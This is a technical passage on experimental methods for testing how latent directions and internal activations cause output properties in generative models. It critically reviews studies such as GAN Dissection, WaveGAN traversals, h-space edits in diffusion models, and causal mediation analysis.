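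Averaging over feature maps also hides which maps respond. If one map rises by 1 and another falls by 1, the average stays the same. A rise of 0.1 in the first layer's average can mean that all 512 maps rose by 0.1 or that a single map rose by 51. The maps behind a spike may also differ from clip to clip. Beguš and Zhou found that individual maps were highly sporadic and noted that the same map may represent different properties in similar clips. The evidence therefore describes the layer's average profile over time and doesn't identify any particular unit or channel.

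Beguš and Zhou looked at individual maps in two further ways. First, they generated 1,000 clips, half with z11 at −15 and half at the opposite extreme. They averaged each of the fourth layer's 64 maps over all the clips and sorted the maps into two clusters. One cluster was active mainly during the hiss, and the other was also active during the rest of the syllable. They had set the number of clusters to two, so the method would have returned two groups regardless of the data. Averaging over both halves also mixes clips with and without [s]. Subtracting one half's average from the other's would have measured the effect of z11 on each map directly. Second, they plotted four maps from each of several layers, but they chose the maps whose shape changed least as z11 moved, so these plots can't show how a typical map responds.

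Beguš and Zhou plotted one traversal for each model. They write that the effects were similar across all sets of clips, but give no measure of the similarity. The two earlier studies suggest that codes differ considerably. Even with z11 at −15, 13 of 100 codes gave no [s], and the value of z11 at which the hiss vanished varied from code to code. For reduplication, Beguš ran 100 traversals of 25 clips each, from (1.5, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1.5). In 55, the output never switched between a plain and a reduplicated form. Of the 45 that did switch, about 25 kept the rest of the word intact, so a single plotted example could have come from any of these groups.

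### Correlations between a layer and the output

The same paper also reports correlations that are easy to confuse with the traversal results. Beguš and Zhou generated 25 random clips, measured properties of the vowel in both the sound and the averaged fourth layer, and correlated the two sets of measurements. The correlation was 0.53 for pitch and 0.62 for intensity, and the R² for vowel duration was 0.97. In a deeper model with nine intermediate layers, the correlation for pitch rose from 0.15 in the sixth layer to 0.85 in the ninth.

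These measurements show how closely a layer's average curve resembles the finished waveform. Curves from layers near the output resemble it more, as one would expect. The measurements are not interventions, because nobody set an activation or a latent to a chosen value.

A layer can affect pitch even if its correlation with pitch is low. In the reduplication model, the correlation for pitch was −0.02 in the first layer, but all information about pitch has to pass through that layer to get from the latent code to the sound. The first layer has only 64 time points per second, too few to trace a vibration at the pitch of a voice, so it must represent pitch in some other form. Beguš and Zhou mention this possibility.

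The figure of 0.53 is also uncertain. It combines pitch values from ten points in each of 25 clips, or about 250 pairs. If all the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.43 to 0.61. But neighbouring pitch values within a vowel are similar, so the pairs are not fully independent. If there were only 25 independent observations, one per clip, the interval would run from 0.17 to 0.77. The correct interval is wider than the first and narrower than the second.

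### Paired runs and response curves

To find out how a direction v affects an activation h in general, an experimenter can repeat the traversal over many codes:

1. Draw N random latent codes z.
2. Run the generator on each code z and on z + αv, for several distances α. If the network draws further random numbers as it runs, use the same ones in every run of that code.
3. Record h in every run and compute the difference h(z + αv) − h(z).
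4. Plot the average difference against α, together with its spread across codes. This plot is the response curve.

Reusing each code pairs the runs, so differences between codes do not add noise to the comparison. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes the same approach with random seeds, using identical lists in every condition because some seeds may yield more realistic images than others.

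Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) used this design in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* to study a generator of sperm whale calls, which are short series of clicks. The latent code has 95 noise values and five "bits" that training encourages the generator to use for distinct properties. They drew 2,500 noise vectors and ran each at every tested value of each bit, from −1 to 12.5. They measured the clicks in the output rather than internal activations, but the calculation is the same for both.

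They concluded that bit 1 mainly controls the number of clicks. Over the whole range, raising bit 1 by one unit added 0.096 clicks on average, while the average changes for the other four bits were between −0.046 and −0.007. For values above 1, however, the average slopes alone would not identify bit 1 as the main control, because three of the other bits had slopes between −0.082 and −0.087, about as steep as bit 1's slope of 0.079.

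The response curves do show a difference between bit 1 and the other bits, whose effects level off above the training range while that of bit 1 does not. An average slope over equally spaced values doesn't reflect this, because the increments add up to the total change and the average therefore depends almost entirely on the two ends of the curve. A bit that changes the clicks early and then stops can have the same average slope as one that changes them steadily.

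Traversals from a single code also give a response curve, but the curve may not hold for other codes. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, studied a VAE with ten latents that generates lane changes and similar manoeuvres. They moved each latent up to three standard deviations in both directions and correlated the distance moved with properties such as speed. They fitted polynomials to test whether each response was straight or curved. Since a tiny but steady response can have a correlation of 1, they also measured the size of the response, in standard deviations of the property, for small moves of 0.1 to 0.5.

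These measurements describe the response well, but only around the average training code, where all the traversals start. In the toy generator, the average code has z2 = 0, so a traversal of z1 from there would keep the unit c = z1 × z2 at zero. The experimenter would conclude that z1 doesn't affect c, although it does for almost every other code. Mammen and colleagues also studied the decoder's hidden layers using probes and clustering, but they didn't examine them during the traversals.

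### Small steps and the Jacobian

As the step becomes very small, the difference divided by the step size approaches a derivative:

[h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε → J(z)v as ε → 0

J(z) is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the latent code. The Jacobian-vector product J(z)v gives the rate at which each activation changes when the code starts to move along v. The experimenter can find this product without computing the whole matrix. Two runs with a small ε approximate it, and automatic differentiation, a standard function of machine-learning software, computes it without that approximation.

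The derivative also describes the effect of an intervention, but an extremely small one, and a larger step can have a very different effect. Suppose a ReLU unit computes h = max(0, z1 − 1). At z1 = 0 the derivative is zero, yet raising z1 by 3 raises h by 2. At z1 = 2 the derivative is 1, which predicts that lowering z1 by 3 will lower h by 3, but h falls only from 1 to 0. The discrepancy remains after averaging over codes. If z1 is standard normal, the average derivative is 0.16, which predicts that raising z1 by 3 will raise h by about 0.48 on average, but the actual average increase is 1.93.

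Saturation causes the opposite error. The last layer of WaveGAN uses tanh, which keeps every value of the waveform between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh at 0 is 1, so the derivative there predicts that raising the input by 5 will raise the output by 5, but the output can't rise by more than 1. In Beguš's experiment with z11 at −25, the hiss reached the maximum amplitude in all 100 clips, so moving z11 further could not have made it louder.

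ReLU also makes the growing spikes in the first layer less remarkable. Along a straight line in latent space, each activation in a network of weighted sums and ReLUs changes linearly except at a finite number of bends. Past the last bend, it either stays constant, often at zero, or grows in proportion to the distance. Pushing almost any latent far enough will therefore make some activations grow without limit. The informative part of Beguš and Zhou's result is that the growth occurred at time points that develop into the hiss.

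Rezvan and colleagues used Jacobian-vector products to study flow-matching models. They added a small random vector to the starting noise, measured how the finished output changed, and divided the change by the step size. They repeated this over many starting points and random vectors to estimate how strongly two features of the output respond together. They also varied the step size and compared their estimates with automatic differentiation, which is a good check because rounding errors distort the estimates when steps are very small and curvature distorts them when steps are large.

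Their method is clearly justified when the model is linear. If y = Jz and the noise z is standard normal, the outputs and their responses to small random steps both have the covariance matrix JJᵀ, so the correlation between two features' responses equals the correlation between the features. In a nonlinear model, these correlations can differ. For example, if two features both equal 1 when z1 is positive and −1 when it is negative, they are perfectly correlated, yet almost every small step leaves both unchanged.

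Rezvan and colleagues first tested the method on a target made of three clusters of points, for which they could calculate the true Jacobian. They also calculated a simpler Jacobian that treats each point as belonging permanently to one cluster. The two differed by less than 0.001 on average at the start and end of the flow but by 0.30 halfway through, which Rezvan and colleagues attribute to overlap between the clusters. Their numerical estimate of the Jacobian still differed from the true one by 0.18 at the end, when the overlap had nearly gone, so overlap does not fully explain its error.

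On images of the handwritten digit 5, the method estimated a correlation of 0.867 between two neighbouring pixels, close to the 0.881 in the real images. But neighbouring pixels are an easy case, because almost any smooth change to a pen stroke affects both pixels.

The last test used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Rezvan and colleagues passed each generated face to a classifier and measured how its scores responded to small changes in the noise. Pointy noses and rosy cheeks have a correlation of 0.40 in the labels, but the estimate from 10,000 generated faces was 0.16. The researchers suspected that heavy makeup was a common cause of both attributes, so they selected about 1,700 faces whose makeup score barely responded to the small changes. Among these faces, the correlation was 0.04.

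Rezvan and colleagues expect more samples to bring the 0.16 closer to 0.40. This seems unlikely, since the random error of a correlation from 10,000 independent faces is only about 0.01. The two numbers probably differ because one compares labels across people and the other compares small changes to a single face.

Rezvan and colleagues state that the drop from 0.16 to 0.04 does not show that makeup causes the other attributes. Selecting faces by how they respond is not an intervention, although changing the starting noise is. The selected faces may differ from the rest in many ways, and a shared correlate of makeup could produce the same drop. Their Jacobians also describe the path from noise to output without identifying any internal activation. To study an activation, an experimenter could instead compute J(z)v for the layer that contains it.

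### A worked design

Suppose an experimenter wants to know which of the WaveGAN's feature maps z11 affects within the range used in training. The four intermediate layers have 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 = 960 maps. The experimenter draws 400 random codes, runs each once with z11 set to 0.5 and once with it set to −0.5, and records every map's mean activation over the clip. For each code and map, the effect is the difference in mean activation between the two runs, measured in standard deviations of the map's activation over ordinary codes. The experimenter uses the first 200 codes to choose a map and the other 200 to test it.

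Suppose the chosen map rises by 0.30 standard deviations on average in the second set, and the effect varies between codes with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√200, or about 0.057, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.41. Without pairing, the experimenter would compare 200 codes at one setting with 200 different codes at the other. The standard error would be 0.10, and the experimenter would need about three times as many codes to reach the same precision.

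The number of observations here is 200, because each latent code is one independent unit. Recording 11 steps for each code would give 2,200 differences, but a code's steps share the other 99 latents, and their errors tend to be in the same direction. Treating the steps as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √11, or about 3.3. Counting every time point or pixel as an observation would understate it even more. Beguš avoided this mistake when analysing 1,088 measurements of hiss from 29 sets of latent values by including regression terms for measurements that shared a traversal or a set. These 29 sets were the ones that produced an [s] somewhere in the traversals, so the result applies to codes that can produce an [s], not to codes in general.

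An average effect of 0.30 is more than five standard errors above zero, but z11 may still lower the map's activation for some codes. If the effects are normally distributed, it does so for about 35% of them. A histogram of the 200 differences would show the negative effects, and the experimenter could then look for the latent that determines the sign.

Testing 960 maps also makes false positives likely. If z11 affected none of them, about 48 would still pass a test at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.00005. If the 960 tests were independent, the largest average produced by chance alone over 200 codes would typically be about 0.19 standard deviations, which looks like a real effect. The experimenter therefore tests the chosen map on codes that weren't used to choose it, where an effect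 that arose by chance would average about zero.

The same rule applies to choosing a direction. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) describes fitting a direction by minimising an error averaged over many latent codes, which guards against a direction that works for only a few of them. But the average error on those codes is still too optimistic, so measuring how well the direction works in general requires new codes. Beguš followed this rule with z11 by using one set of clips for the regressions and another for the interventions.

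Even a corrected test on new codes establishes only that the effect is not zero, and almost no effect is exactly zero in a densely connected network. Comparing the effect with those of control directions of equal length is more useful. In this WaveGAN, the 93 latents that the regressions did not link to [s] can serve as controls, each moved from 0.5 to −0.5 in the same codes. A search over 960 maps will probably find one that responds strongly to any given latent, so each control's best map must also be selected on the first 200 codes. Each latent's effect on its selected map is then measured on the second 200. If z11 is no different from the controls, the probability that its effect is the largest of the 94 is 1 in 94, or about 1%. With 94 latents, 400 codes and two settings, the whole experiment takes 75,200 runs of a small generator.

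## How can one test whether an activation affects the output?

An experimenter can test whether an activation affects the output by keeping the latent code fixed, overwriting the activation partway through the run, and comparing the new output with the original. This procedure can isolate a single channel, whereas a latent traversal changes thousands of activations together.

### Choosing the replacement value

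The experimenter has to decide what to put in the activation's place, and each choice answers a different question.

| Replacement value | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of removing the activation's whole contribution |
| The activation's mean over many runs | The effect of removing what is particular to this sample |
| The activation's value in another run | The effect of giving this sample another sample's value |
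| A fixed high value | Whether a strong activation is enough to produce some property |

Suppose an activation h equals 4 in every run and the output is y = 2h. Replacing h with zero lowers y from 8 to 0, but replacing it with its mean or its value in another run changes nothing. The large effect of zeroing h could mislead an experimenter who wants to know why one image contains a tree and another does not, because h contributes equally to every output and so explains none of the differences between them. Zero is also a normal value for many units after a ReLU, where they are often at zero, but a unit that is always near 4 never reaches it in normal use.

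Switching a unit off and switching it on can also lead to different conclusions about whether it affects the output. Suppose the output y is the larger of two activations, h1 and h2. If both equal 1, setting either one to zero leaves y at 1, and only setting both to zero lowers it. If both start at zero, raising either one to 1 raises y. So a unit may still be able to affect the output even when ablating it has no effect, because another unit may have the same effect.

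### Matching units to objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched units off and on in GANs that generate pictures of churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes. They wanted to know whether these GANs have internal variables for objects like trees and doors, and whether those variables cause the objects to appear. A unit here is a channel, whose activations form a low-resolution map of the image. The layer they studied most has 512 units.

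They began with observation. For each unit, they enlarged the map to the size of the image and marked the pixels where the activation exceeded a threshold. A separate segmentation network labelled the pixels of the same image as tree, door, window and so on, using 336 classes of object as well as parts and materials. They then compared the unit's marked region with the region of each class by intersection over union (IoU):

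IoU = (average number of pixels in both regions) / (average number of pixels in at least one region)

If a unit marks 30 pixels, trees cover 25 and the two regions share 20, the intersection over union (IoU) is 20/35, or 0.57. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. For two regions of equal size, an IoU of 0.34 means about half of each overlaps the other.

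Bau and colleagues also compared these labels with people's descriptions of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The segmentation method gave 154 of these a confident label, and raters judged 149 of the labels accurate. Looking only at the strongest examples can mislead. In one of the other five cases, people called a unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated it most, but over 1,000 images the unit matched ceilings more often.

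A high IoU shows only a correlation. The unit's map and the finished image both depend on the latent code, so a unit can mark trees accurately even if the later layers don't use its output, like unit a in the toy generator. IoU also scores each unit separately, but Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on several units together. In a living-room generator, 65 of a layer's 512 units matched sofas, and the overlap scores don't show which of them the generator needs to draw a sofa.

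### The average causal effect

To find out, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units off and on. They switched a unit off by setting it to zero and on by setting it to its mean activation at places where the class is present. The average causal effect (ACE) of a set of units on a class is

ACE = E[area of the class with the units on] − E[area of the class with the units off]

The averages are over latent codes and image locations. Each class's area was divided by its ordinary average area so that rare classes could be compared with common ones.

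Suppose trees ordinarily cover 10% of an image, 25% with the units on, and 4% with them off. The ACE is 21 percentage points, or 2.1 when divided by the ordinary 10%. Adding trees contributes 1.5 and removing them contributes 0.6. Removal can contribute at most 1, because the area can't fall below zero, but insertion can contribute up to 9 for a class that ordinarily covers 10% of the image. A large ACE can therefore come from units that add many trees and remove none, so the two parts need to be reported separately.

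There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that determined how far they forced it off or on. They used the overlap scores only to set the starting weights. They then adjusted all the weights together to maximise the average causal effect (ACE), with a penalty that kept the weights small, and selected the 20 units with the largest weights. In church images, ablating more of the highest-ranked tree units removed more of the trees but left the buildings.

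### Which objects disappeared

In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units for each class and measured the result in 1,000 images. The ablations removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms, as hard as removing tables from conference rooms. In some scenes the generator replaced windows with similar objects, such as paintings.

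Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. Conference rooms have chairs and bedrooms have windows, so the generator never had to learn to leave them out. Redundancy would explain the results equally well. If 65 units contribute to tables, the same number that matched sofas in the living-room generator, ablating 20 leaves 45 that still contribute. An experimenter could test this by ablating more units until the tables vanish and checking how much of the rest of the room survives. Under either explanation, the 20 units affect tables, because ablating them shrank the tables.

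Insertion showed more clearly how an effect depends on context. Bau and colleagues forced the same 20 door units to the same value at single locations in church scenes. On buildings, this often produced a door that matched the wall in size, orientation and material, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. No door appeared in the sky or on trees. They traced the change through the later layers and found that it grew until layer 12 and was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress a door in the wrong place.

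The door units therefore cause doors only where other activations permit them. Averaging over every location would include large areas of sky and make the effect look weak, although it is strong on walls. Sometimes the intervention enlarged an existing door instead of adding a new one, and measuring door area does not distinguish between these outcomes.

### Switching off units that cause defects

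Some units were active where the generated images had visible defects. A person looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 512 units and found 20 such units within about ten minutes. Bau and colleagues then set these 20 units to zero and compared the resulting images with real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are in features computed by an image classifier.

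| Intervention | FID | Edited image judged more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 defect units set to zero | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units set to zero | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Ablating 20 random units didn't improve the images, so the choice of units matters. But the comparison somewhat favors the defect units. Bau and colleagues computed the FID on 10,000 images in which the defect units were highly active, so the improvement from 43 to 27 applies to these images and not to the generator's average output. The random units were probably less active in the same images, so setting them to zero would have been a smaller change. Ablating 20 other units with equally high activations would have been a harder test.

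Bau and colleagues also selected units automatically. For each unit, they computed the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that the person had chosen.

### Copying channels between samples

GAN Dissection needs a segmentation network with a label for every class of interest. Besserve and colleagues needed no labels because they took the replacement values from other samples. They drew two latent codes, z1 and z2, and ran the generator on both. In one layer, they kept most channels at their values for z1 and set a chosen group to its values for z2. The later layers then computed a hybrid image. If the generator produces faces and the group controls hair, the hybrid should show the first face with the second face's hair.

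The influence map records how much each pixel changes on average:

influence map = E|y(z1, with the group's values from z2) − y(z1)|

Each pixel's value in the map is an average over many pairs of codes. Averaging the map over all pixels gives the group's overall influence. Both values depend on how much the channels vary and how strongly they affect the image. If a channel is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and changes a pixel by w for each unit of activation, the pixel's value in the map is about 1.13 × |w| × σ. A channel can therefore have a faint map even when the image is very sensitive to it, if its activation is nearly the same in every sample.

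Besserve and colleagues computed a map for every channel and grouped similar maps into modules. They smoothed each map and marked the quarter of the pixels with the highest values. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates all the maps as sums of a few template patterns, and assigned each channel to the pattern that contributed most to its map. Since every map has the same number of marked pixels, the grouping depends on where a channel acts, not how strongly.

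On CelebA faces, Besserve and colleagues grouped a β-VAE's channels into three modules, one each for the background, the face and the hair. They chose the number three, but a stability test supported it. When they clustered two overlapping subsets of the channels separately, more than 90% of the shared channels received the same label with three clusters, and considerably fewer did with four. Three clusters were also the most stable for DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, but they matched human concepts less well, and one combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head. Pixel-by-pixel maps suit CelebA unusually well because its faces are centred. If an object appeared in different places, its map would be blurred.

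In BEGAN, a GAN with more layers and sharper images, changing one layer had little visible effect, so Besserve and colleagues had to replace channels from the same cluster in two successive layers. This transferred the hair in one module, the eye contours, nose and mouth in another, and the eyelids and face shape in the last. They think the larger number of layers is the most likely reason two had to be changed. Another possible reason is that BEGAN has connections that bypass some layers and could carry information about the original face past the edit.

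They also tried BigGAN, which has bypass connections too. Mixing a rooster with an ostrich produced images of a similar bird against a changed background. Mixing a koala with a teddy bear produced, among other things, a teddy bear in a tree and a bear with a teddy's texture and a koala's colour. These images show that intermediate activations affect both object and background, but because they are selected examples, they do not establish how often a copied group transfers only one property.

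### Faithful counterfactuals

A hybrid may be an image that the generator could not have made from any latent code. Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if it turns every image the generator can make into another image it can make. They prove that an intervention is faithful if the new values are ones the group can take in an ordinary run and no latent variable feeds both the group and any other channel in its layer.

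Suppose the latents z_B determine the group of channels and the other latents, z_A, determine the remaining channels. A hybrid of two runs takes the remaining channels from the first run and the group from the second. A single code that combines z_A from the first run with z_B from the second would produce exactly the same activations, so the hybrid is the ordinary output for that code.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the toy generator, a = z1 and b = z1 + z2 share the ancestor z1, yet one can swap b freely, because setting z1 = a and z2 = b − a produces any pair of values. If b instead equalled z1, the two units would always be equal, and swapping one would create a pair that never occurs. Whether that swap is faithful depends on how the output is computed from a and b. If the output has two pixels with the values a and b, the swap makes an image that the generator cannot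 otherwise produce. If the output is a + b, the swap gives a result that the generator can also produce normally, so an ordinary-looking output doesn't guarantee that the activations behind it could occur without the swap.

In most trained generators, nearly every channel depends on nearly every latent, so the condition rarely holds exactly. Besserve and colleagues checked BEGAN's hybrids indirectly with the FID, which was scaled so that the distance between real photographs and ordinary generated faces equals 1. Hybrids from the three modules were 1.02, 1.14 and 1.16 from the photographs, and 0.04 to 0.10 from the ordinary generated faces. The hybrids as a group looked much like the generator's usual output, but this doesn't show that each one was faithful. Unfaithful hybrids can be useful, for example when they place an object against a background that never accompanied it in training.

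### Several kinds of intervention on VAEs

In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) changed a property of the input image, moved single latents, copied single activations between runs, and estimated how much of an effect passes through each component. They trained six types of VAE on five datasets with three random seeds each, or 90 models in all.

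Roy and colleagues' main measure, causal effect strength, is the average squared change in the image when they set one latent to a fixed value. Because it measures the effect of latents, it doesn't test whether an activation affects the output. Copying single activations tests this most directly of the four procedures, but they give no overall score for it, which they name as a limitation.

On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, a standard VAE had an average effect strength of 8.23 and a disentanglement score (DCI) of 0.10. A β-VAE had a lower average effect strength, 5.02, but a higher DCI, 0.31. Across types of VAE, the correlation between effect strength and DCI was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes, each calculated from at most five types. Roy and colleagues conclude that this trade-off appeared in every dataset, but they found no significant correlation in two of the four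 datasets where they could test it.

Roy and colleagues' results for the VQ-VAE show how an intervention can fail to reach the output. This model replaces each encoded vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 vectors before decoding. A small change to a latent often doesn't change which entry is nearest, so the decoder receives the same input. On dSprites, the average effect strength was only 0.17, and just one of ten latents had a noticeable effect. This doesn't show that the decoder ignores its input. They suggest swapping whole codebook entries instead.

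Their estimates for the encoder also need careful interpretation. In a β-VAE trained on dSprites, they estimate that about 14% of the effect of changing a shape passes through the first layer, 12% through the second and 0.1% through the third, and they conclude that the early layers contribute most. But each layer of this encoder receives input only from the one before, so the whole effect has to pass through the third layer, and copying all of that layer's activations from one run to another would transmit it. The 0.1% figure must describe something narrower than the full layer, so it doesn't show that the layer matters little.

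### Bottleneck activations in diffusion models

A diffusion model runs its network at every denoising step, so an experimenter has to choose the steps as well as the layer. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy image to a small grid of activations, called the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. Extra connections carry detail past the bottleneck. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) named the space of bottleneck activations h-space. They edited images by adding a learned vector Δh to these activations, and report that h-space is linear and that edits behave similarly across images and consistently across steps. They applied the method to three network architectures and five datasets of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and artworks.

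Adding Δh in the obvious way has a surprisingly weak effect, and the arithmetic of a denoising step explains why. With no fresh noise, the next image is

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P + D,

where P is the model's current prediction of the finished image, D is a term that restores part of the noise, and ᾱ is the fraction of the image's variance that is signal at a given step. The model computes both terms from a single estimate of the noise. If Δh raises this estimate, P falls and D rises, so the changes partly cancel. Suppose that ᾱ goes from 0.50 to 0.55 in one step and the noise estimate at a pixel rises by 1. The first term falls by 0.74 and the second rises by 0.67, leaving a net change of −0.07.

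Kwon and colleagues avoid the cancellation by using the altered activation only in P. As *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) writes the step,

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P(h + Δh) + D(h).

In the example, this makes the immediate change about ten times as large. But the bottleneck now has two values within one step, which never happens in ordinary use. The edit shows that the bottleneck can change the image through P, but the effect is larger than it would be if the same change reached both terms.

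*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) used one altered value for both terms. With a larger multiple of the direction, the edited images looked very similar to those from the asymmetric procedure. This is better evidence that the bottleneck affects the output, because the method simply changes h, but the images were compared by looking at examples.

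The asymmetric procedure is still in use. As *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes it, the experimenter adds Δh during the early, noisy steps, then lets the model run normally, and adds fresh random noise in the last steps. A paired comparison has to use the same added noise with and without the edit. *CASL* (2026) uses the procedure as a baseline and learns Δh from 100 training images and pairs of text descriptions, one of the original property and one of the desired property. Training Δh to produce a smile can show that a change to the bottleneck can produce one, but not that the model makes this change when it generates a smiling face by itself.

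Taking an activation's new value from another image is closer to ordinary use. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, combined the features of two images during generation to insert the content of one into the other.

### Switching sparse features on and off

Shifting the whole bottleneck doesn't identify which part of it matters. Single neurons are an obvious next choice, but many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder offers another way to divide up a layer. It is a small network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The experimenter can then add or subtract one feature at chosen places in the image:

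new activation = old activation + A × f,

where f is the feature's vector and A is the strength at each place.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that generates images in one to four steps. They chose the four of its 11 transformer blocks that most affected the image and recorded those blocks' activations for 1.5 million prompts. In their main experiments, each block's autoencoder had 5,120 features, with 160 active at each spatial position.

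To test the features, Surkov and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same starting noise, such as one for a cute pig and one for a cute bunny. A segmentation network located the animals. They then reran the bunny prompt, subtracting features that were more active in the bunny and adding those more active in the pig. They measured how different the result looked from the original bunny and how well it matched the pig prompt. A good intervention improves the match while changing little else. After checking by hand that the images and segmentations were suitable, they ran the test on 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, such as changing an object, a colour or a style.

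Surkov and colleagues compared the features with neurons, and with a simple baseline that copied the block's whole update inside the segmented region. For the same amount of change to the image, sparse features matched the other prompt better in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes moved elsewhere instead. The baseline was also highly effective. As more features were transferred, the results approached the baseline, as expected, because transferring every feature is the same as transferring the whole update, apart from the autoencoder's errors. The advantage of sparse features is therefore finer control, and the experiment doesn't show that the model computes with these features.

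At every step, the larger SDXL model runs its network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the results, which SDXL Turbo does not do by default. Adding the same feature to both runs weakened its effect, another case of cancellation that might have led an experimenter to conclude that the feature hardly mattered. Surkov and colleagues therefore added the feature to one run and subtracted it from the other.

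Surkov and colleagues also counted how often their procedure selected features from each block. It mostly chose features from one block for colour, material, background and style, and from another for objects and poses. They were surprised that it chose few from an early block, down.2.1, because switching that block's features on by hand had strongly changed the images. The procedure may have chosen few because it ranks features by how much their activity differs between the two prompts, without measuring their effect on the image. The counts therefore have the same weakness as the overlap scores in GAN Dissection, and the interventions by hand are better evidence about whether down.2.1 affects the output.

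## How can one test whether an activation carries the direction's effect to the output?

A traversal can show that a direction changes an activation, and overwriting the activation can show that the activation changes the output. Even together, these results don't show that the direction changes the output through the activation. In the toy generator with a threshold at 10, for example, unit a could affect the output only at values far above those the direction produced.

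The two effects may also occur for different latent codes. Suppose that an activation h equals z1 when z2 is negative and 0 otherwise, and that the output y equals h when z2 is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising z1 by 1 raises h by 0.5 on average, because h changes for only half the codes. Raising h by 1 raises y by 0.5 on average, because y changes for only the other half. Multiplying these averages gives an estimated effect of 0.25 through h, but changing z1 does not change y for any code.

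If h is a whole channel, the direction may change one part of it while the output depends on another. For example, the direction may change the upper left corner of a feature map while the smile depends on the lower right. The direction then changes the channel, and the channel changes the smile, but the direction doesn't change the smile through the channel.

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such broken chains are normal in neural networks, because each unit has many inputs and most effects can bypass it. The exception is a bottleneck, a set of activations through which all the information must pass. Each complete layer of the WaveGAN that Beguš and Zhou studied is a bottleneck, but finding which part of the layer carries z11's effect on the sound requires an experiment.

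### Crossing two runs

The experiment needs four runs for each latent code. Let M be the activation or group of activations being tested, and let Y be a number that measures the property of interest, such as a classifier's score for smiling.

1. Run the generator on z and store the activation M(z) and the score Y(z).
2. Run it on z + αv and store M(z + αv) and Y(z + αv).
3. Run it on z again, but overwrite M with M(z + αv). The score is Y(z, M(z + αv)).
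4. Run it on z + αv again, but overwrite M with M(z). The score is Y(z + αv, M(z)).

As in paired traversals, all four runs use the same random numbers. The scores give three effects:

total effect = Y(z + αv) − Y(z)

indirect effect = Y(z, M(z + αv)) − Y(z)

direct effect = Y(z + αv, M(z)) − Y(z)

The indirect effect is the change in the score when only M behaves as if the code had moved. The direct effect is the change when the code moves but M does not respond. "Direct" here means only that the effect bypasses M, and it may still pass through thousands of other units. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) took these definitions from Pearl and applied them to neurons and attention heads in language models, to measure how much of the effect of changing gender in a prompt passes through each one. (An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from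 one position in the text to another.)

StyleGAN and BigGAN also feed the code into later layers. If an experimenter overwrites a complete layer with its values from the changed run, those later layers still receive the old code, so the experimenter may see only part of the total effect.

Suppose the smile score is 0.20 for z and 0.80 for z + αv, so the total effect is 0.60. Putting the changed activation into the baseline run gives a score of 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.15. Putting the baseline activation into the changed run gives 0.50, so the direct effect is 0.30. The indirect and direct effects add up to only 0.45, because the remaining 0.15 appears only when M and the rest of the network change together.

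This gives two reasonable answers for how much of the effect M carries. Transplanting the changed activation adds 0.15, a quarter of the total effect, while restoring the baseline activation removes 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, half of it. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) calls the amount that restoring removes the "total indirect effect" and the amount that transplanting adds the "pure indirect effect", using terms from the statisticians Robins and Greenland. The total indirect effect and the direct effect always add up to the total effect when all three are differences in the same score. With the pure indirect effect, which the 2020 paper used, this is guaranteed only for linear models.

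Roy and colleagues define mediation strength as the effect that a component carries divided by the total effect. This ratio can mislead when paths work against each other. Mueller repeats an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder causes the ducking, which causes the survival, but the boulder's total effect on survival is zero because the hiker would also have lived without it. Making the hiker duck when there is no boulder doesn't affect survival, but keeping the hiker upright when the boulder comes is fatal. The ducking therefore carries a protective effect that exactly offsets the boulder's direct effect, and calculating mediation strength would require dividing by zero.

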